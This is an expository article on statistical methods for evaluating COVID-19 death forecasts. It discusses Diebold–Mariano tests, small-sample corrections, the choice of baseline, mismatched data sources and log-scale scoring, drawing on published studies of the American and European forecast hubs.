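Here $T$ is the number of weeks, $\bar{d}$ is the mean differential, $\hat{\gamma}_0$ is the variance of the differentials and $\hat{\gamma}_j$ is the covariance between differentials $j$ weeks apart. The analyst chooses $M$, which sets how many weeks apart two differentials can be and still be treated as correlated. This formula is one of several ways to estimate the long-run variance, $\sigma^2$. The test uses only the forecast errors, so it works without knowledge of how a team made its forecasts.

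Suppose the differentials over eight weeks are 30, 50, 40, −10, −30, −20, 10 and 50 deaths. The ensemble is closer by 15 deaths on average, and the standard deviation is 30. If the weeks were unrelated, the statistic would be √8 × 15/30, or 1.41. But each week's differential tends to be similar to the previous week's, so with $M = 2$ the estimate of $\sigma$ rises to 36.5 and the statistic falls to 1.16.

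### Why 20 weeks contain less than 20 weeks of evidence

Four-week forecasts of cumulative deaths made on successive Mondays have three weeks in common. An unexpected surge in deaths in one week therefore affects the errors of four forecasts in a row. Suppose each loss differential is the sum of four independent, equally variable weekly surprises. Differentials one, two and three weeks apart then have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the variance of their mean is about four times what it would be without the overlap. Twenty weeks of four-week forecasts would then contain about as much information as five independent results.

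One-week forecasts don't overlap, so their errors should be uncorrelated if the forecasts make the best use of the available data. But over the 40 weeks that Coroneo and colleagues studied, the correlation between errors in successive weeks was 0.71 for the ensemble and 0.83 for UMass-MechBayes. Some of this correlation comes from a jump in the average error in November 2020. Within the two halves of the period, the ensemble's correlation was lower, at 0.22 and 0.56.

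Diebold and Mariano's original variance estimate ignores dependence beyond the overlap, so it would treat these one-week errors as unrelated. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that at longer horizons this estimate is often negative in small samples, which makes the statistic impossible to calculate.

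### The correction for small samples

The standard test compares the statistic with 1.96, as if $\hat{\sigma}$ were exactly right. With 20 observations, $\hat{\sigma}$ can be far off, and differences then appear significant too often. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, raised the threshold to allow for the uncertainty in $\hat{\sigma}$. When they applied the method to surveys of professional economic forecasters, some of the forecasters' apparent superiority over a random walk (economists' version of a persistence forecast) disappeared.

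For 20 weeks, their rule sets $M$ at 4, the square root of 20 rounded down. The 5% threshold depends on the ratio $b = M/T$, here 0.2:

$$1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b^2 - 0.5324b^3 = 2.57$$

A second version of the test estimates the variance from the slowest fluctuations in the differentials. Its threshold is 2.78, from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

Coroneo and colleagues checked both versions of the test on 10,000 simulated samples of 20 weeks in which the two forecasts were equally accurate. A test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in 5% of them.

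| Dependence between weeks | Usual threshold | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Covariance version** | | |
| None | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| Moderate | 14.2% | 6.5% |
| Strong | 19.2% | 9.7% |
| **Slow-fluctuation version** | | |
| None | 11.9% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 12.7% | 5.2% |
| Strong | 14.4% | 5.7% |

The correction works well unless dependence is strong. In that case, the covariance version still gives about twice as many false positives as it should. The higher threshold also makes real differences harder to detect. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, showed that the test loses power as dependence grows. Past a certain point it has no power, and it rejects the null hypothesis even when the forecasts are equally good.

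### The ensemble against a fitted curve

Coroneo and colleagues used forecasts of cumulative national deaths for the weeks from 20 June 2020 to 20 March 2021. They included the eight teams that had submitted forecasts without interruption, the hub's ensemble, and a "core ensemble" that averaged the eight teams' forecasts. Errors became much more variable in November 2020, so they tested the first 20 weeks and the last 20 separately.

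The benchmark was a quadratic curve fitted by least squares to the last five weekly cumulative death totals. If the curve predicted a falling total, which is impossible without a correction to the data, the benchmark was the latest total instead.

The table shows the hub ensemble's MAE relative to the curve's, with the covariance version of the test statistic. Positive statistics favor the ensemble, and those beyond ±2.57 are significant at the 5% level.

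| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **June–October 2020**, relative MAE | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Test statistic | −1.84 | 1.88 | 3.07 | 3.45 |
| **November 2020–March 2021**, relative MAE | 2.05 | 1.14 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Test statistic | −2.76 | −0.64 | 1.10 | 1.49 |

The ensemble did significantly better than the benchmark at three and four weeks in the first half, and significantly worse at one week in the second half. The other version of the test gives the same results, except that the one-week loss is significant only at the 10% level. Coroneo and colleagues conclude that the ensemble never did significantly worse than the benchmark, but their one-week results for the second half contradict this.

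At four weeks, the ensemble's average error was 5,710 deaths smaller than the curve's in the second half, compared with 4,642 in the first. The larger advantage wasn't statistically significant because the weekly differences in error varied far more. The 95% interval for the advantage, calculated from the test statistics, runs from about 1,200 to 8,100 deaths in the first half and from about −4,200 to 15,600 in the second. The second-half result is therefore compatible with a large advantage or a sizable disadvantage, and doesn't show that the ensemble had stopped being useful.

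The significant wins also depend somewhat on the split. Among four-week forecasts, only UMass-MechBayes had a significantly lower absolute error than the curve over all 40 weeks. Both ensembles were significantly better than the curve when Coroneo and colleagues used percentage errors, which give the winter less weight.

Ten forecasts, four horizons and two halves gave 80 tests. If every forecast were exactly as good as the curve, about four would be significant at the 5% level by chance. In the covariance version, 23 were significant, so chance can't explain the overall pattern. Eight of these favored the forecasts, all at three or four weeks in the first half, and came from UMass-MechBayes, GT-DeepCOVID and the two ensembles. The other 15 favored the curve, 13 of them at one week.

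Coroneo and colleagues also tested the teams' forecasts against the hub's ensemble. In the first half, the ensemble was more accurate than every team at every horizon, and the difference was sometimes significant. In the second half, MOBS-GLEAM_COVID was significantly more accurate than the ensemble at all four horizons.

### When predicting too few deaths costs more

Coroneo and colleagues also used an asymmetric loss called linex, which penalizes forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high:

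$$L = e^{z} - z - 1 \qquad z = \frac{\text{outcome} - \text{forecast}}{\text{deaths in the target week}}$$

If 1,000 people die in the target week, a forecast that is 1,000 too low has a loss of 0.72 and one that is 1,000 too high has a loss of 0.37. For misses of 2,000, the losses are 4.39 and 1.14. The asymmetry therefore grows with the size of the error, from about twofold to almost fourfold.

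With this loss, almost no difference beyond one week was significant at the 5% level, and the ensemble's wins in the first half were no longer significant. Coroneo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the teams tending to predict too few deaths. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ensemble's average linex loss at four weeks in the first half was only 5% of the curve's, an even bigger advantage than on absolute error. It's more likely that a few weeks with large errors dominated the curve's average. One miss with $z = 3$ has a loss of 16, more than a third of the curve's total over the 20 weeks. Such large losses in a few weeks make the variance large, so even a big average difference may not be significant.

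The comparison is also a little unfair to the teams, because the hub asked for the median, and a team that expects to be scored by linex should predict more deaths than that.

### Why the curve is hard to beat at one week

A quadratic curve through cumulative deaths amounts to a straight trend in weekly deaths. Working through the least-squares formula, its forecast of next week's deaths is

$$0.8\,y_t + 0.8\,y_{t-1} - 0.6\,y_{t-3}$$

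where $y_t$ is the latest weekly count. If the last four counts are 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300, the curve predicts 1,400 and persistence predicts 1,300. During the long rise of late 2020, a baseline like this would have had an advantage over persistence. Something similar happened in Germany that autumn, when extrapolating the latest growth rate was as accurate at one week as the German ensemble.

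Following a trend becomes risky at longer horizons. The curve in this example predicts 6,200 deaths over four weeks. If deaths instead stay at 1,300 a week, the total is 5,200 and the curve's error is 1,000, ten times its one-week error. This is probably the main reason the ensemble did so much better against the curve at four weeks than at one.

In an appendix, Coroneo and colleagues tried a different benchmark, an autoregressive model of the logarithm of weekly deaths:

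$$\log y_t = \mu + \phi \log y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $\phi = 1$, this model gives the persistence forecast. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\phi = 1$, it predicts growth of about 10.5% a week. Both numbers were estimated from recent weeks (five according to the text, ten according to the chart captions). The results were similar to those for the curve. No team beat the autoregressive model at one week, and several were significantly worse. Differences at two weeks were almost never significant, but some teams were significantly better at three and four weeks.

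So the one-week result doesn't depend on the quadratic shape. But both benchmarks can follow a trend, and neither test shows how the ensemble would have done against plain persistence on the same data.

### Mismatched death totals

The one-week result may have a second explanation. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub told teams that it would score death forecasts against data from Johns Hopkins University, but Coroneo and colleagues scored them against totals from the CDC website.

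A mismatch like this matters much more for cumulative deaths than for weekly deaths. Suppose a team's data show 300,000 deaths so far and the scorer's data show 303,000. Even if the team predicts the coming weeks perfectly, its cumulative forecasts will be 3,000 too low at every horizon. A curve fitted to the scorer's totals, as the benchmark apparently was, avoids this error.

Coroneo and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but their results allow a rough check. The table shows by how many deaths the ensemble's forecasts were too low on average.

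| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2020 | 879 | 988 | 1,151 | 1,309 |
| November 2020–March 2021 | 4,630 | 5,657 | 6,751 | 7,973 |

The ensemble's total was 4,630 deaths too low after one week, and the shortfall then grew by only about 1,100 a week. If it had predicted 4,630 too few deaths every week, the shortfall would have reached 18,520 after four weeks. The slower growth is as expected if the forecasts started from a total about 3,500 too low and then missed another 1,100 deaths a week. The same calculation for the first half gives a starting gap of about 735.

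In an October 2020 version of the study, covering 15 weeks of forecasts from May to August, Coroneo and colleagues reported errors that varied even less across horizons. The ensemble was too low by 1,506, 1,289, 1,338 and 1,571 deaths at one, two, three and four weeks.

In the second half, each of the eight teams was at least 3,900 deaths too low on average at one week, while the curve was 379 too high. The teams used very different methods, so a common starting gap seems more likely than eight separate errors of judgment, although models of the same epidemic can also make the same mistakes.

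Subtracting such a gap from the ensemble's errors gives an estimate of how much it would matter. This is easier with RMSE than with MAE, because RMSE depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the errors, which Coroneo and colleagues report.

| Ensemble's RMSE relative to the curve's | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **June–October 2020**, as published | 1.29 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
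| Without a constant gap of 735 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| **November 2020–March 2021**, as published | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Without a constant gap of 3,516 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

With the gap removed, the ensemble beats the baseline at one week in the first half but still loses in the second, though by much less than before. A constant gap therefore can't explain the whole result, but a gap that changed over the winter might explain more of it.

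Ma and Yang's comparison supports this idea. They scored the ensemble's national forecasts of weekly deaths against Johns Hopkins data from July 2020 to October 2021, at most about 70 weeks, and found a one-week RMSE of 1,389. Even if all that error had occurred in the 20 winter weeks, the RMSE for those weeks would have been at most about 2,600. Coroneo and colleagues report 5,872 for the ensemble and 2,968 for the curve. The hub built its weekly and cumulative ensembles separately, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

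The cause of the gap is less certain. According to the Miami Herald, the CDC had counted 70,802 deaths on a day in May 2020 when Johns Hopkins had counted more than 71,500. A difference in that direction would make the forecasts look too high, not too low. The difference could have reversed by the test period, which came later, but the May counts are a reason not to attribute the gap to the choice of source with any confidence. Later revisions could also explain the gap. Coroneo and colleagues don't specify whether they used the CDC totals as first published or as later corrected. If officials later added old deaths to earlier dates, every forecast would seem to have started too low, and the curve would also have used corrected data that no forecaster had at the time.

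The ensemble's loss at one week is therefore weak evidence that it was worse than a simple trend. Its wins at longer horizons are more reliable, because a starting gap would have made them look smaller than they were.

### Why 50 states are not 50 trials

In the October 2020 version, Coroneo and colleagues also ran separate tests for New York, California, Florida and Texas, which seems like an obvious way to get more data. The teams generally did worse against the curve in these states than nationally, and none significantly beat it in New York, California or Texas. At one week in New York, all eight teams had significantly larger absolute errors than the curve at the 10% level, but the ensemble didn't.

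Four separate tests, each on 15 weeks of data, have little power. A panel test combines the states. The simplest one averages the loss differentials across states each week and applies the Diebold–Mariano test to the weekly averages. This works however strongly the states are correlated, because the variance of the weekly averages reflects that correlation.

Treating every state and week as a separate observation would be a mistake, because a national wave or a holiday reporting delay affects many states at once, and a model that handles it badly will make errors in many of them.

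The formula for the error of an ensemble also applies here, with states in place of models. If all states' differentials are equally variable and any two in the same week have a correlation of 0.1, 50 states carry about as much information as eight independent ones, or about three if the correlation is 0.3. Twenty weeks of forecasts for 50 states give 1,000 differentials, but with a correlation of 0.3 they are equivalent to 64 independent ones. If the overlap between four-week forecasts cuts this to a quarter, the equivalent number falls to 16. An analyst who assumed 1,000 independent results would then get a standard error about eight times too small.

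An average over all states can also hide differences. If the ensemble is better by ten deaths in 25 states and worse by ten in the other 25, the average differential is zero. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2020) develops tests of whether two forecasters are equally accurate on average and whether they are equally accurate within each of several groups. For death forecasts, the groups could be large and small states. *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2023) also allows tests on groups of time periods, such as the weeks of one wave.

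An earlier version of Timmermann and Zhu's *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data* sets out conditions under which even a single period can be enough for a test. The test treats shocks that affect every state as given. Once a national surge is taken into account, the states' remaining errors may be nearly independent of one another, so 50 states can provide real evidence about that week. But the result applies only to that surge, and a different one might favor a different forecast.

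Coroneo and colleagues suggest a panel test as a natural next step for the hub's forecasts. Simpler counts need the same caution. The American ensemble beat the official baseline in all 55 places. The chance of that in 55 independent coin tosses is about one in 36 quadrillion, but the places weren't independent, so that figure is meaningless. The weekly record is better evidence because averaging over the states gives one result per week. Forecasting one week ahead, the ensemble had a lower average WIS than the baseline in 70 of 73 weeks. Even if only one week in four provided new information, that would be about 18 results, nearly all in the ensemble's favor.

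## Rescoring against other baselines and scales

Most comparisons so far use persistence as the baseline and measure errors in deaths. Other reasonable choices can change whether the same forecasts beat the baseline. For example, the American ensemble did worse than a quadratic curve one week ahead, although it beat persistence in other evaluations. Scoring the logarithms of the counts also changes the result, because it gives small states and weeks with few deaths much more influence.

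### Five simple baselines

Suppose a state reports 800 deaths in one week and 1,000 in the next. Deaths then peak, with 1,150 one week later and 1,050 four weeks later. An ensemble predicted 1,100 and 1,350 for those two weeks, so it missed by 50 and 300. The table shows what five baselines would have predicted and the ensemble's error divided by each baseline's error.

| Baseline | Forecast for $h$ weeks ahead | 1 week | 4 weeks | Relative error, 1 week | Relative error, 4 weeks |
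|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | $y_t$ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 6.00 |
| Recent trend | $y_t + h(y_t - y_{t-1})$ | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Constant growth rate | $y_t\,(y_t/y_{t-1})^h$ | 1,250 | 2,441 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Autoregression | $\mu + \phi^h(y_t - \mu)$ | 960 | 862 | 0.26 | 1.60 |
| Seasonal average | mean for the same week in past years | 700 | 760 | 0.11 | 1.03 |

The autoregression pulls each forecast back toward a long-run level $\mu$, here 600 deaths, at a speed that depends on $\phi$, here 0.9. The seasonal average does not use the latest counts. The example uses past averages of 700 and 760 deaths for the two target weeks, but forecasters could not have calculated this baseline for COVID-19 in 2020 because there were no data from earlier years.

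At one week, the ensemble beats four of the baselines and ties with the recent trend. At four weeks, it beats only the two that extend the rise. A single forecast just before a peak is an extreme case, and the ratios would be closer together over a whole year. But baselines that follow a trend would still do well in a long rise and badly at a peak, and persistence would do the opposite.

### Persistence and trend on national deaths

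Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher (2022), in *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts*, compared the American and European ensembles with persistence and with a version of the recent trend. Week-to-week changes are noisy, so they took the trend from a smoothed curve and added it to the latest count. The table shows the summed absolute errors of one-week forecasts. The European counts cover the EU, its free-trade partners and the United Kingdom.

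| One-week forecasts | Persistence | Recent trend | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, June 2020 to June 2021 | 52,660 | 49,925 | 52,885 |
| US, June 2020 to January 2022 | 94,108 | 93,645 | 84,870 |
| Europe, May 2021 to January 2022 | 30,353 | 28,769 | 30,942 |

The ensemble did no better than persistence in the first American test, and its error was 10% lower than that of persistence in the longer one. Ma and Yang found a larger advantage, with the ensemble's national one-week error 29% lower than that of persistence.

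The difference seems to come from the persistence scores. The first row converts to an error of about 1,000 deaths a week for both the ensemble and persistence. Ma and Yang found a similar error for the ensemble (966) but a much larger one for persistence (1,370). They took persistence from New York Times counts but scored it against Johns Hopkins data. Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher apparently calculated persistence from a later download of the Johns Hopkins series, which included many corrections, and scored it against the same series. A forecaster in 2020 would have used uncorrected counts from the same source used for scoring, so the ensemble's real advantage was probably between the two results.

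The recent trend beat the ensemble by 6% in the first American test and lost to it by 9% in the longer one. The longer test also used much more smoothing, which flattens the trend and brings its forecast closer to persistence. The total errors of the trend and persistence baselines in that test differ by only 0.5%. The European row is harder to interpret because Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher write in their discussion that the European ensemble had the lower total error, which contradicts the totals they report.

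At four weeks, the ensemble's total error in the first American test was 87,717, about 35% lower than the recent trend's. In the longer test, the trend was more accurate than the ensemble in only 16% of weeks. The quadratic curve showed the same pattern for the same reason.

Whether most models of COVID-19 cases looked useful depended on the baseline. According to Medical Xpress (2024), a study of American forecasts found that more than two thirds of the models failed to beat a baseline of unchanged case counts, but only one third failed to beat a linear trend.

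### Ten baselines on the same forecasts

*Mind the Baseline* (Stapper and Funk, 2025), the most systematic test of this problem, evaluated ten baselines on data from COVID-19 and influenza hubs. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline. A claim that "most models beat the baseline" therefore means very little without knowing which baseline was used.

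The software manual *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl*, by Stapper and Funk, describes ten baselines, presumably the same ones. They include the latest value, the mean of recent values, the values at similar dates in earlier seasons, a straight or curved trend, exponential smoothing and autoregression. The software can add prediction intervals to a central forecast by methods such as resampling past errors or assuming a bell-shaped distribution. Two "persistence baselines" with the same central forecast can therefore have different WIS values.

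Stapper and Funk set out criteria for a suitable baseline and found that none of the ten baselines met them all. Calibration and accuracy, for example, can conflict, because a baseline's intervals can contain the right share of outcomes even if its central forecasts are poor and easy to beat.

The range of 10% to 93% is for influenza, which has regular seasons, so it isn't a guide to how much the choice of baseline matters for COVID-19 deaths. Results from Germany in autumn 2020 suggest the choice can matter a good deal for COVID-19 deaths too. The German ensemble's one-week error was less than half that of a persistence forecast, but practically equal to that of a forecast assuming a constant growth rate.

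The choice of baseline also changed the order of the models in Stapper and Funk's study. Dividing every model's average error by the same number can't change their order, but dividing each model's error by the baseline's error in each place and then averaging the ratios can. Suppose model A misses by 50 deaths in a large state and 8 in a small one, while model B misses by 60 and 4.

| Baseline's errors (large state, small state) | Model A's average ratio | Model B's average ratio | Better model |
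|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 4 | 1.25 | 0.80 | B |
| 50, 40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | A |

The first baseline is accurate in the small state, so A's errors there look large by comparison. The second is so inaccurate there that both models look excellent, and the ranking depends on their errors in the large state. A geometric mean of the ratios would put B ahead with either baseline.

The American evaluation largely avoids this problem. Cramer and colleagues left the baseline out of the pairwise comparisons and divided by its score only at the end, so a different baseline would have multiplied all the relative scores by the same factor and left the ranking unchanged. If the baseline's score had been 20% lower, the ensemble's relative WIS would have been 0.76 instead of 0.61. The ensemble would still have ranked first, but some of the 17 other models (out of 26) that beat the baseline might not have done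 so.

### Why the horizon pattern reverses for influenza

American flu forecasters have long used a seasonal average as a baseline. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* describes one built from 17 past seasons, excluding the 2009–10 pandemic. For each week of the year, the researchers fitted a smooth distribution to the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness in that week of those seasons. They used its median as the central forecast.

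This baseline is equally accurate at every horizon, because its forecast for the second week of January is the same whether someone makes it in December or the week before. Persistence gets less accurate as the horizon grows. In the hypothetical example below, the same model therefore appears to gain on persistence and fall behind this baseline at longer horizons.

| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
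|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's MAE | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| Persistence's MAE | 12 | 20 | 28 | 36 |
| Seasonal average's MAE | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Relative to persistence** | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| **Relative to seasonal average** | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Fewer models should therefore beat a seasonal average at three or four weeks than at one or two. But when forecasts of American deaths were compared with a persistence baseline, more models beat it at longer horizons. We can't tell from either pattern whether four-week forecasts are good in absolute terms.

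The seasonal average isn't always hard to beat. In a comparison of flu models reported by Infection Control Today, Reich and colleagues found that over half consistently beat it at one, two and three weeks across all US regions. The latest data presumably helped the models, since a flu season that starts early or is unusually severe soon departs from the average.

Flu forecasters have since switched to predicting hospital admissions and comparing their models with a persistence baseline. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The models may have improved, but the baseline may also have been easier to beat in the second season, and the set of models changed. The flu ensemble fell from second to fifth in accuracy over the same two seasons, so the share of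 models that beat a baseline isn't a good measure of how well an ensemble performs.

### Baselines for places with few deaths

*Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models* (Keyel and Kilpatrick, 2023) tested ten baselines, or null models, on human cases of West Nile virus in American counties. The three strongest overall were a negative binomial distribution, a forecast based on past cases, and "Always Absent", which predicts no cases anywhere. Most of the ten did significantly better than the overall mean, which many studies use as their only comparison. Keyel and Kilpatrick call the overall mean "the lowest bar" and argue that researchers need a combination of null models.

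West Nile virus is a rare, seasonal, mosquito-borne disease, so the ranking of the ten baselines may not apply to COVID-19 deaths. But the "Always Absent" baseline suggests that in places such as Guam or Vermont, a forecast of zero or of the recent average might be harder to beat than persistence.

Suppose a state's weekly deaths vary randomly around a constant level, with a standard deviation of 2. A forecast of the long-run average has an RMSE of 2. Persistence has an RMSE of 2.8, because it adds the noise in the latest count to the noise in the next one. A model could then have a 20% lower error than persistence and still do worse than the long-run average. The American ensemble's relative WIS in Vermont was 0.9. Deaths there did rise and fall over the pandemic, which a long-run average would have missed, but a WIS 10% lower than that of persistence is weak evidence that the ensemble could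 predict those changes.

### Scoring the logarithms of the counts

Changing the scale of the scores has a different effect from changing the baseline. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, suggest taking logarithms of the forecasts and the outcomes before scoring them. For a single number, the error becomes

$$\left|\log(\hat{y} + 1) - \log(y + 1)\right|$$

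with 1 added because zero has no logarithm. When the forecast is close to the outcome and the counts aren't tiny, this is roughly the percentage error divided by 100. A forecast of 1,100 deaths when 1,000 occur has a log error of 0.095, and a forecast of 110 when 100 occur has almost the same error, 0.094.

The main argument for this scale is that epidemics grow and shrink by multiplication. If deaths start at $y_0$ and grow at an average rate $r$, they reach $y_0e^{rh}$ after $h$ weeks. A model that starts from the same count but predicts growth at a rate $\hat{r}$ has a log error of $h\,|\hat{r} - r|$ (ignoring the added 1), so the score measures how well the model estimated the growth rate.

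Scoring forecasts by their error in deaths penalizes overestimating growth more than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose deaths stand at 1,000 and grow at a rate of 0.1 a week, reaching 1,492 after four weeks. A model that expects no growth predicts 1,000 and misses by 492. A model that expects a rate of 0.2 predicts 2,226 and misses by 734. Both models are wrong about the rate by 0.1 and have a log error of 0.4, but the second has a 49% larger error in deaths. Scoring in deaths therefore favors cautious forecasts during a rise, which may be a poor incentive if the purpose is to warn hospitals.

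The log scale also gives more weight to the start of a wave. If deaths double from 100 to 200, a persistence forecast is off by 100. If they later halve from 1,000 to 500, it is off by 500, but the log error is about 0.69 in both cases. In the European hub's data, Bosse and colleagues found that missed peaks contributed heavily to scores in natural units, while missed upswings from low levels counted for more on the log scale.

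### What happened to the European rankings

Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models that had forecast both cases and deaths in 32 countries, using forecasts from March 2021 to December 2022. For any single target, the models ranked in much the same order on the log scale as on the original scale. The order changed more when scores were averaged over many weeks and countries, because the log scale changed which ones counted most in the average. The average scores on the two scales also agreed less at longer horizons.

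The European hub's ensemble remained the best of the seven on both scales. This is reassuring for ensembles, but Bosse and colleagues had first removed an average of 13.5% of the weekly death counts as anomalies, along with a few extremely inaccurate forecasts, because they wanted to show the effect of the scale on clean data.

On the log scale, the persistence baseline scored worse relative to the other models for cases, and apparently for deaths too, because of its intervals rather than its central forecast. The intervals often reached down to zero, and the distance from 0 to 50 deaths is very large in logarithms. A bigger lead over persistence in log WIS may therefore come from how the baseline's intervals were built. Comparing the log errors of the central forecasts as well would show whether it does.

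### How much a small state should count

In the European death forecasts, scores in natural units rose almost in proportion to the size of the forecast. In the equations that Bosse and colleagues fitted to two-week forecasts, the ensemble's typical WIS is about 54 times higher when it predicts 1,000 deaths than when it predicts 10. On the log scale, the typical WIS falls from about 0.35 at 10 deaths to 0.22 at 1,000. Small countries therefore have almost no influence on the average score in natural units, but slightly more than large countries on the log scale.

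Scoring on the log scale would probably reduce the American ensemble's overall advantage, because Vermont would have about as much influence as New York. The ensemble's relative WIS was 0.9 in Vermont and 0.4 in New York. Evidence on hospital admissions fits this expectation. AMJ's *Infectious Disease Forecastability and Forecasts* summarizes a study in which larger American populations had more predictable admissions for COVID-19 and flu. Ensembles had lower errors where admissions were more predictable, but baselines didn't.

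Very small counts are also a problem on the log scale. A forecast of 2 deaths when a state reports none has a log error of 1.10, the same as a forecast of 299 when 99 occur, though few people would consider those mistakes equally serious. Adding 10 instead of 1 to the counts before taking logs reduces the first error to 0.18 and leaves the second at 1.04. Bosse and colleagues suggest trying several values to see how much weight each location gets. As a rule of thumb, the added number makes little difference to counts more than five times its size.

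The better scale depends on the purpose. Errors measured in deaths suit an agency that distributes supplies, but someone who wants to know whether a model captures how epidemics grow has good reason to prefer the log scale. Bosse and colleagues recommend using log-scale scores in addition to the usual ones.

### Before and after the peak

How hard a baseline is to beat also depends on the phase of the outbreak. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,799 past outbreaks of 13 diseases in *IDOBE* and tested 11 forecasting methods on them. Exponential smoothing did best before the peak, and a neural network called the Temporal Fusion Transformer did best after it. Simpler neural networks did consistently well in both phases.

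The table shows the average percentage error of four of the methods at each horizon.

| Method | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA (autoregression and related terms) | 67.1 | 95.3 | 130.4 | 166.2 |
| Exponential smoothing | 56.1 | 69.0 | 82.6 | 99.9 |
| Simple neural network | 65.3 | 68.1 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 49.5 | 58.6 | 65.5 | 72.8 |

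The simple neural network was less accurate than exponential smoothing at one week but far more accurate at four. With exponential smoothing as the baseline, the network would therefore appear to improve as the horizon lengthened, although its own error hardly changed.

The neural networks had an advantage in this test. Adiga and colleagues trained them on 60% of the outbreaks, while the two statistical methods used only data from the outbreak in progress, sometimes just eight weeks of it. The team also assigned outbreaks to the training and test sets at random, so a network could have trained on a COVID-19 wave in Indiana and then been tested on the same wave in Ohio, which would be impossible in real-time forecasting.

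Their main score, which divides each forecast's WIS by the count that later occurred, has another weakness. Bosse and colleagues warn that this kind of scaling can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose 50, 100 and 200 cases are equally likely. An honest forecaster would report the median, 100, which has an average error of 0.50 after division. A forecast of 50 scores 0.42, so the forecaster would do better by reporting a number that is probably too low. Percentage errors have the same problem, but taking logarithms before scoring avoids it.

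*IDOBE* is indirect evidence about death ensembles because it contains cases, hospital admissions and doctor visits but no deaths, and persistence isn't among its 11 methods. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (2026) found a related pattern in flu admissions. It estimated how adding each model changed the accuracy of many small ensembles. Around the peak, models with flat forecasts improved accuracy, including a random walk, which repeats the latest value, while a cubic trend reduced accuracy the most.

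Persistence is thus an unusually strong baseline at a peak and an unusually weak one while deaths are rising. An ensemble will look worse against persistence in an evaluation period with many plateaus than in one with long, steep waves, even if it forecasts equally well in both.

### One fixed baseline or several

The best argument for a single baseline is that it makes results comparable. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* (2026) reports that the American COVID-19 and flu hubs share one, and applies it to West Nile virus. Cramer and colleagues describe their version as a neutral reference point. A fixed baseline also prevents researchers from trying ten and reporting the one their model beats most easily. The range of 10% to 93% for influenza makes this a serious concern.

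Comparisons over time need a fixed baseline too. Slides from the Center for Health Security's *June Summer Series 2026* compare seasons by the ensemble's improvement over a baseline. By this measure, flu forecasts have been getting better, while COVID-19 forecasts have been worse since 2024–25. But a fixed formula is harder to beat in some years than others. If COVID-19 waves have become flatter, persistence has become more accurate, and an ensemble's lead could shrink even if its own forecasts are as accurate as before. The slides also raise the possibility that some seasons are harder to forecast than others.

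The reason to use several baselines is that each tests for something different. A forecast that beats persistence at four weeks adds information beyond the latest count. One that beats a recent trend at one week does more than extend that trend, and one that beats a recent average in a small state does more than smooth out noise. The European hub's organizers acknowledge in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* that the right baseline for epidemics isn't obvious and that their choice affected the scores.

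These arguments are compatible, because a hub can keep persistence as its permanent reference, name two or three other baselines before the season starts, and publish the results for all of them. The hub shouldn't require an ensemble to beat whichever baseline turned out best in each week, because nobody could have picked that baseline in advance.
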